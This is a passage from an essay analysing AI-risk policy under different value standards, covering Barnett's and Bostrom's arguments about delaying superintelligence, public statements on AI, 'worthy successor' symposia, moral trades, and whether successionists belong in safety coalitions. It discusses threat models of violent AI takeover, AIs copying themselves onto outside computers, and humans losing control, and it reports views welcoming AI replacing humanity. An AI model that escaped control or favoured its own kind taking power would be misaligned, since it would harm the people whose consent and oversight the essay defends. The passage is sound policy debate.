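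Finally, people who decline a survey may differ from those who answer it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the group hid the topic in its invitations and sent many reminders so that views about AI risk would not affect who took part. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If sceptics drop out more often than worried people, the average forecast of catastrophe will be too high. Describing outcomes without value words might keep more sceptics in the survey, especially if the first page includes the futures they expect.

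## Finding policies that people with different values can support

Ruth and Daniel may never agree on whether a world of flourishing AIs would be a catastrophe, but they will both live under whatever AI policy their government adopts. The table shows how someone who judged by only one standard would probably view four kinds of policy.

| Value standard | Alignment research | Delaying advanced AI | Preventing a violent takeover | Protecting the welfare of AIs |
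|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-survival | For | For, if it makes extinction even slightly less likely | Strongly for | Indifferent, unless mistreated AIs are more dangerous |
| Human-control | For, if the AIs answer to humanity and not to a few people | For, if it makes a permanent loss of control less likely | For, though people can also lose control peacefully | Indifferent, but against giving AIs political power |
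| Existing-people | For | For, if it saves more people than it costs | Strongly for | Indifferent |
| Impartial-welfare | For, if humans would run the future better than misaligned AIs | For, if the extra time improves the future | For, unless the AIs would build a better future than humans | Strongly for |

Preventing a violent takeover comes closest to having everyone's support. Suppose that, in the earlier forecast with outcomes A to E, better security turned half of the futures in which AIs kill everyone into futures in which humans flourish and stay in control. The risk would fall from 25% to 12.5% by the human-survival standard, from 50% to 37.5% by the human-control standard, from 35% to 22.5% by the existing-people standard, and from 25% to 17.5% by the impartial-welfare standard. Daniel's figure falls least because some of the violent AIs would have gone on to live good lives. But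 he also has reason to support the policy because an AI that kills eight billion people for being in its way probably cares little about anyone's welfare, so it would be a poor choice to look after other minds.

Ruth and Omar have no reason to oppose inexpensive rules against making AIs suffer. Protections that also give AIs power would be harder for them to agree on. If AIs could vote and companies could copy them by the million, Omar would soon face the loss of control he fears.

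### Barnett on the case for delay

Delay is harder to agree on. Matthew Barnett, who thinks misaligned AIs might produce about as much well-being as humans would, has also criticised the usual argument for slowing AI down. He describes it roughly as follows:

1. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future, while a delay would only postpone that value slightly. So even a tiny cut in the risk is worth a long wait.
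2. Slowing AI down gives people time to make it safer, which makes it less likely that humans will die out or permanently lose power.
3. So we should slow AI down, even if people now alive have to wait longer for better medicine.

Barnett objects that the first two steps concern different losses. The first is about losing nearly all the value of the future, as an asteroid strike might cause, while the second is about humans losing their lives or their power. If AIs carried on a civilisation, the second loss could happen without the first. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a civilisation of AIs would be worth much less than ours. Barnett accepts that someone could defend this premise, for example by arguing that AIs won't be conscious or will suffer terribly. But he thinks people who favour delay rarely defend it, and mostly rely on an unstated preference for the human species.

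One reader replied that Barnett had misplaced the burden of proof, because the claim that AIs would create as much value as humans is a strong one. Barnett answered that an AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than ours, and that because this uncertainty is symmetrical, we should suspend judgment until there is better evidence.

Another reader argued, much as Shah did, that AIs are less likely than future humans to share our values. Barnett asked whose values "ours" meant, since people disagree so much. The reader said openly that he valued human civilisation over AIs that had killed everyone. That is a good reason for Ruth to want a delay, but Daniel doesn't share that preference.

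Barnett is right that the argument about asteroids doesn't carry over to AI unchanged, but that doesn't mean Daniel should be neutral about delay. If the future could last billions of years, a year's delay loses at most about a billionth of its value. Suppose a future run by humans would be better by 1% of the best feasible value than one run by misaligned AIs, and a year's delay makes a takeover one percentage point less likely. The delay then gains 1% × 1%, or one ten-thousandth of the best feasible value, at least 100,000 times what it loses.

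By the same calculation, if humans would do 1% worse than the AIs, the delay would lose one ten-thousandth instead. Daniel's view of delay therefore depends on whether humans would do slightly better or slightly worse than the AIs, which nobody can measure. Greenblatt's reasons for expecting humans to aim better than AIs suggest that humans would do better. Even if the two futures looked equally good, waiting would keep the choice open.

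### What a year's delay costs people now alive

Barnett's own doubts about delay come mostly from concern for people now alive, for whom a year's delay is not a negligible harm. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.7% of the world's population. If a successful AI would prevent those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile by the existing-people standard only if it cuts the risk of everyone's death by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

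This calculation counts every life. The yes-or-no version of the standard would exclude the 60 million, because they are a small minority and AI doesn't kill them. But anyone who holds the standard because they care about living people will want to include them.

The threshold also depends on the initial risk from AI. If that risk is p and a year's delay cuts it by d, the share of people who die is, on average, p with an immediate launch and 0.7% + 99.3% × (p − d) with a delay. The two are equal when d is about 0.7% × (1 − p). With a 20% risk, the threshold is about 0.56 points, because a fifth of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

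Barnett gave similar numbers to a reader who had once used a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe as a cautious lower bound. If a ten-year pause halved that risk, it would save 1% of people on average. During the pause, about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the population, would die of causes that AI might have prevented. The reader agreed that if future lives count for nothing, a pause is a bad idea when it cuts the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected a larger cut. Once they were using the same standard, they disagreed only about how much a pause would reduce the risk.

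The threshold would be lower if AI prevented fewer deaths. If AI could prevent only half of them, a year's delay would need to cut the risk by about 0.35 percentage points. The threshold would also be lower if governments slowed only the most dangerous systems and let work on specialised medical AI continue.

### Bostrom's surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) covers this trade-off in the most detail. Bostrom's earlier definitions of existential catastrophe covered the whole future of intelligent life, but here he deliberately considers only people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

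His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, he assumes everyone will face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. If AI would extend lives by only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

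These limits rest on averages. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of people killed. On that reading, a plan that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. One reader thought this ruined the argument, because hardly anyone would accept such a plan unless they expected to survive. The reply was that the simple model shows only what increases life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that later models add some of what it leaves out.

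In one of those later models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, and m₁ is the rate afterwards. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the results for many combinations, including these:

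| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the danger is high and research moves at a moderate speed. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, people don't need to wait long.

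The best delay depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year because that rate, held constant, gives a life expectancy of 40 years. Only about 0.7% of people actually die each year, because most are still young. With a 0.7% death rate and a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to about twelve years. Twelve years is probably too long, since the death rate among people now alive will climb as they age. But eight months is probably much too short, because it rests on a death rate more than three times the likely rate for the next few years.

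Other assumptions can also lengthen the delay. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies a wait of 29 years instead of an immediate launch. If better medicine arrived without superintelligence, fewer people would die during the wait. But giving extra weight to those who are worst off shortens the delay, because people who are old, ill or very poor generally have more to gain from an early launch.

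Bostrom summarises his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they could build a superintelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and use it in their work.

He doesn't recommend a particular policy, and lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as coming too early, pushing research into secret military programmes, or becoming a permanent ban. He finds the idea of a leading company using its lead over competitors to take extra precautions relatively attractive, because this needs no new authority and ends when others catch up. But leads were only a few months at the time, so this would do little for people who want to wait years.

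### Häggström's reply

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish the analysis of living people now and leave future generations for later work, which might come too late. Bostrom discusses people who care about others, but only others who are already alive. Häggström cares about people who haven't been born yet, and the model doesn't account for that concern.

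He also doubts that many people want what the model maximises. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, even if the risk were 1%. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

A reader told Häggström that he would certainly accept a 1% risk of extinction for lives of 1,000 years, and would seriously consider 20%. Without superintelligence, he expected humanity to destroy itself or fall under a dictatorship within 1,000 years. Häggström said that people should at least have a say before anyone takes such a risk, and that it takes a lot of wishful thinking to put the risk as low as 20%. They agreed that asking people would be good, though the reader warned against assuming what they would say.

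Barnett asks people to compare two futures. In one, everyone now alive enjoys 100 years of utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens take over the planet. In the other, everyone now alive suffers for two years and dies painfully, but new humans replace them. Barnett expects most people to choose utopia, although humanity then dies out. He is probably right, but this shows only that people care more about a century of happiness than about the species. To find out whether they care about the species at all, he would need to offer the same 100 years in both futures and change only who comes next.

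In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote its calculations as a general argument for speeding up AI. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not defend concern for existing people as the correct view on its own, but that it might be one of several moral views that share influence over a decision in a "moral parliament". Mei, who gives the existing-people standard 10% of her confidence, could use the paper this way, giving Bostrom's numbers some weight without letting them decide the question.

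### Four public statements

Large groups of people with different values have agreed on short public statements about AI. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't specify a policy. In October 2025, another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably.

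The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

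In November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check how developers manage them, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

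The next table shows whether someone who judged by one standard alone could support each statement.

| Statement | Human-survival | Human-control | Existing-people | Impartial-welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 2023 | Yes | Yes, but it leaves out comfortable life under AI rule | Yes | Yes, if AIs that replaced humans would probably do worse |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Only if the wait saves more people than it costs | Yes, if the wait improves the future |
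| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tools don't lead to a permanent ban | Yes |
| British call, 2026 | Yes, as a way to survive | Yes | Yes, if it doesn't hold back life-saving AI for long | For now, but not for ever |

The pacing letter has the broadest appeal because it calls only for the option to slow down. That option has few drawbacks until someone uses it, and people can support it while disagreeing about when to use it. The 2025 statement calls for the delay itself, so anyone who accepts Bostrom's model has to work out whether the danger is high enough to justify it.

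Daniel would have trouble with the word "always" in the British call. He could accept human control while nobody knows how to build a successor that would live well, but neither he nor Faggella could promise to reject every possible successor forever. Omar would want to keep the word, but he might ask for more because the call is mainly about control of AI systems. People could keep that control and still gradually lose the power to decide their own future.

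People with very different views about the future of AI signed the pacing letter. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several of their reasons in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Micah Carroll of OpenAI said the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed, but opposes stopping, promised to fight any permanent pause, and hopes that many artificial superintelligences will one day share the galaxy with us.

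### The worthy successor symposia

Some people building AI would welcome a successor much more openly. In 2025 Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor", which about 100 people attended, according to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella wrote to the reporter that the event was about the "posthuman transition", not about AI that serves humanity as a tool forever.

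That September he organised another, at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with staff from think tanks that influence US AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called Carson brave for coming and said it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

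Attending a symposium doesn't mean agreeing with it, as Carson's presence shows. Vox found a range of views among attendees. Some wanted to keep an enhanced version of humanity, and others wanted to merge with machines. A biologist expected only a select group to make it through the merger. Nobody counted how many of the company employees there wanted AI to replace us, so the symposia are evidence that such views exist at major AI companies, but not that they are common.

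The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that she had heard influential people say they were indifferent to whether humans stay in charge, or would even prefer AIs. She didn't think this was the majority view in the laboratories. One of the people she had heard was more worried by the question "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", where "monkeys" meant humans.

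### Agreeing on actions, or trading

People can support the same policy for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement in 1995. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people think we have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all vote for the same law without discussing why. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers should cooperate in this way.

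People with different values could support a rule that laboratories must be able to stop an AI system from copying itself onto outside computers. Ruth would support it because an escaped AI might kill everyone, Omar because nobody could overrule such an AI, and Daniel because nobody would have checked whether it was conscious or kind. If a company asked for an exemption, however, their different reasons could lead them to disagree. Daniel might grant one for a system that he was sure would live well, but Ruth would not.

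In a moral trade, which Toby Ord described in 2015, people support things they wouldn't otherwise want in exchange for things they value. Suppose a vegetarian thinks eating meat is a serious wrong, and a meat-eater thinks neglecting the global poor is. The meat-eater could give up meat if the vegetarian gives more to charities that help the poor. Each would then think the world had improved, though neither had changed their values.

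Ruth and Daniel could make a similar trade. Ruth doesn't much mind how laboratories treat AIs, so she could back a law that makes laboratories look for signs of distress in their systems. In return, Daniel, who doesn't much mind which species governs the Earth, could back a law against handing power to AIs without a worldwide vote. Each would give up little compared with what they gain.

Ord points out that such deals need two kinds of trust. Daniel has to trust Ruth to keep her side of the bargain, and he has to trust that she wouldn't have backed the welfare law anyway, since otherwise his concession gains him nothing. Both kinds of trust are easier to establish between two friends than between two political movements.

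Bostrom suggested a much larger compromise in a 2014 book on superintelligence. He considered the possibility that the morally best future would turn all the matter within reach into something that produces as much pleasure as possible, leaving no room for us. He proposed setting aside the Milky Way for humans and using the other hundred billion or so galaxies for pleasure. Daniel would lose about one part in a hundred billion of what he wanted, and Ruth would keep a galaxy in which people could live for billions of years. Even if AIs could reach only the four billion galaxies mentioned in the dispute over p(doom), Daniel would lose about one part in four billion.

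If the arrangement held, it could satisfy all four standards. Humans would survive and govern themselves, nobody now alive would have to die for it, and the universe would be full of well-being. But humans would lose more than 99.999% of the other galaxies, which would still be a catastrophe to someone who thinks humanity has a claim to them.

It is much less clear whether the arrangement would hold. Ruth and Daniel could both sign it, but neither would control the distant galaxies. AIs with the resources of billions of galaxies could take the last one at any time, and no court could stop them. People would therefore have to settle the terms before they gave up power, while they could still refuse to build the AIs or could build ones that would keep the agreement. Daniel also needs some assurance that the AIs would be able to feel, because otherwise he would have agreed to leave almost all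 of the universe without any experience in it.

### What vague wording leaves undecided

Mowshowitz thinks the pacing letter is deliberately ambiguous, and that this was the right choice because blunter wording would have attracted fewer important signatures. By his count, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. He thinks people can reasonably sign it whether or not they believe AI threatens human survival.

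Nate Soares is less satisfied. He suspects that readers will take "address emerging risks" to mean today's problems, such as AI models that break into other companies' computers, while some signatories may mean machines that replace humanity as the smartest beings on the planet. Soares also dislikes the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because it presents AI as a good thing that merely needs some care, when AI also has the potential to wipe us out.

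The vagueness does little harm as long as everyone wants the same next step. The tools for slowing AI down would be useful to Omar, who wants humans to stay in control permanently, and to Faggella, who wants time to build a worthy successor. Mowshowitz quotes Faggella supporting the letter as a middle way between international tyranny and releasing uncontrollable AI "in all directions".

But suppose the tools exist and governments have used them to halt development for five years. Researchers then present a system that has passed every safety test, shows strong signs of being conscious and happy, and could run most countries better than their politicians do. Faggella would say the pause has served its purpose and the handover can begin, while Omar would say the purpose was to prevent a handover. The letter includes no guidance on which of them is right, so whichever officials were in charge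 at the time would decide for everybody.

By then Omar and Faggella might also have stopped trusting each other. Omar could feel that Faggella had used his support to build what Omar most feared, while Faggella could suspect Omar of turning a pause into a ban. They could have discussed this more easily earlier, when neither knew what kind of system would arrive or who would be in office.

Agreeing on a procedure could fill part of the gap without settling which successors are good. Signatories might agree that nobody will hand permanent power to AIs without the free consent of a large majority of the world's people, and that minorities will keep somewhere to live under human government. Ruth, Omar, Daniel and Faggella would all have to give something up. The 2025 statement already includes a weak version of this procedure, requiring strong public support before anyone develops superintelligence.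 Vague wording is sensible for steps that people can reverse, such as building tools or agreeing to inspections. It would be dangerous in a treaty that decides who holds power permanently, because people might not discover what they had agreed to until they could no longer change it.

### Whether successionists belong in the coalition

Sun gives the main reason to exclude people who want AI to replace humanity. She says it is very hard to make progress on safety policy when those involved can't even agree that humans should stay in control of their governments. Someone who wants humanity replaced could also weaken a rule while helping to write it, for instance by drafting an exception for "sufficiently advanced" systems. Few people have the skills to build the most advanced AI, so the private beliefs of a handful could affect everyone else.

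Secrecy makes this worse because voters can't hold people accountable for aims they don't know about. Sun heard these views off the record, and Vox could attend the New York event only by agreeing not to name anyone except the main speakers. About two thirds of Americans in the Blue Rose Research poll wanted humans to make all major decisions, so a coalition that visibly included successionists might lose more supporters than it gained.

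The first reason to include them is that some already work on AI. If an agreement excluded them, they would still be in their laboratories but would have no commitments to keep. Excluding them would also be hard, because those who already share their views only off the record could stop sharing them at all.

Many successionists also share aims with everyone else. Shiller and Sutton reject force, and Faggella supports the ability to slow down. Anyone who wants a worthy successor has reason to be alarmed by a race that is likely to produce an unworthy one. Successionists may be less help with alignment research, since Vox reports that many of them think it is wrong to align AIs with human values at all.

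A ban on successionists would also require a definition of the term. Daniel is a successionist in the broad sense, but he doesn't want anyone to die and would gladly support rules against a violent takeover. It would make little sense to treat him like the researcher who told Vox he was fine with humans not surviving.

It seems better to ask people what they will commit to than what they believe. A coalition could accept anyone who publicly promises not to help AIs take power without people's consent, whatever they hope for in the long run. People who decide whether to release a system or hand over power should face a stricter test, because a promise is hard to enforce once the AIs are in charge. Judges step aside from cases in which they have a stake, and an official who would prefer AIs to rule has a stake in whether they are given power. Daniel could make the promise and help write the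 rules on AI welfare. But Ruth could reasonably ask him to say publicly what he would count as a good successor before he took a job deciding whether to switch one on.
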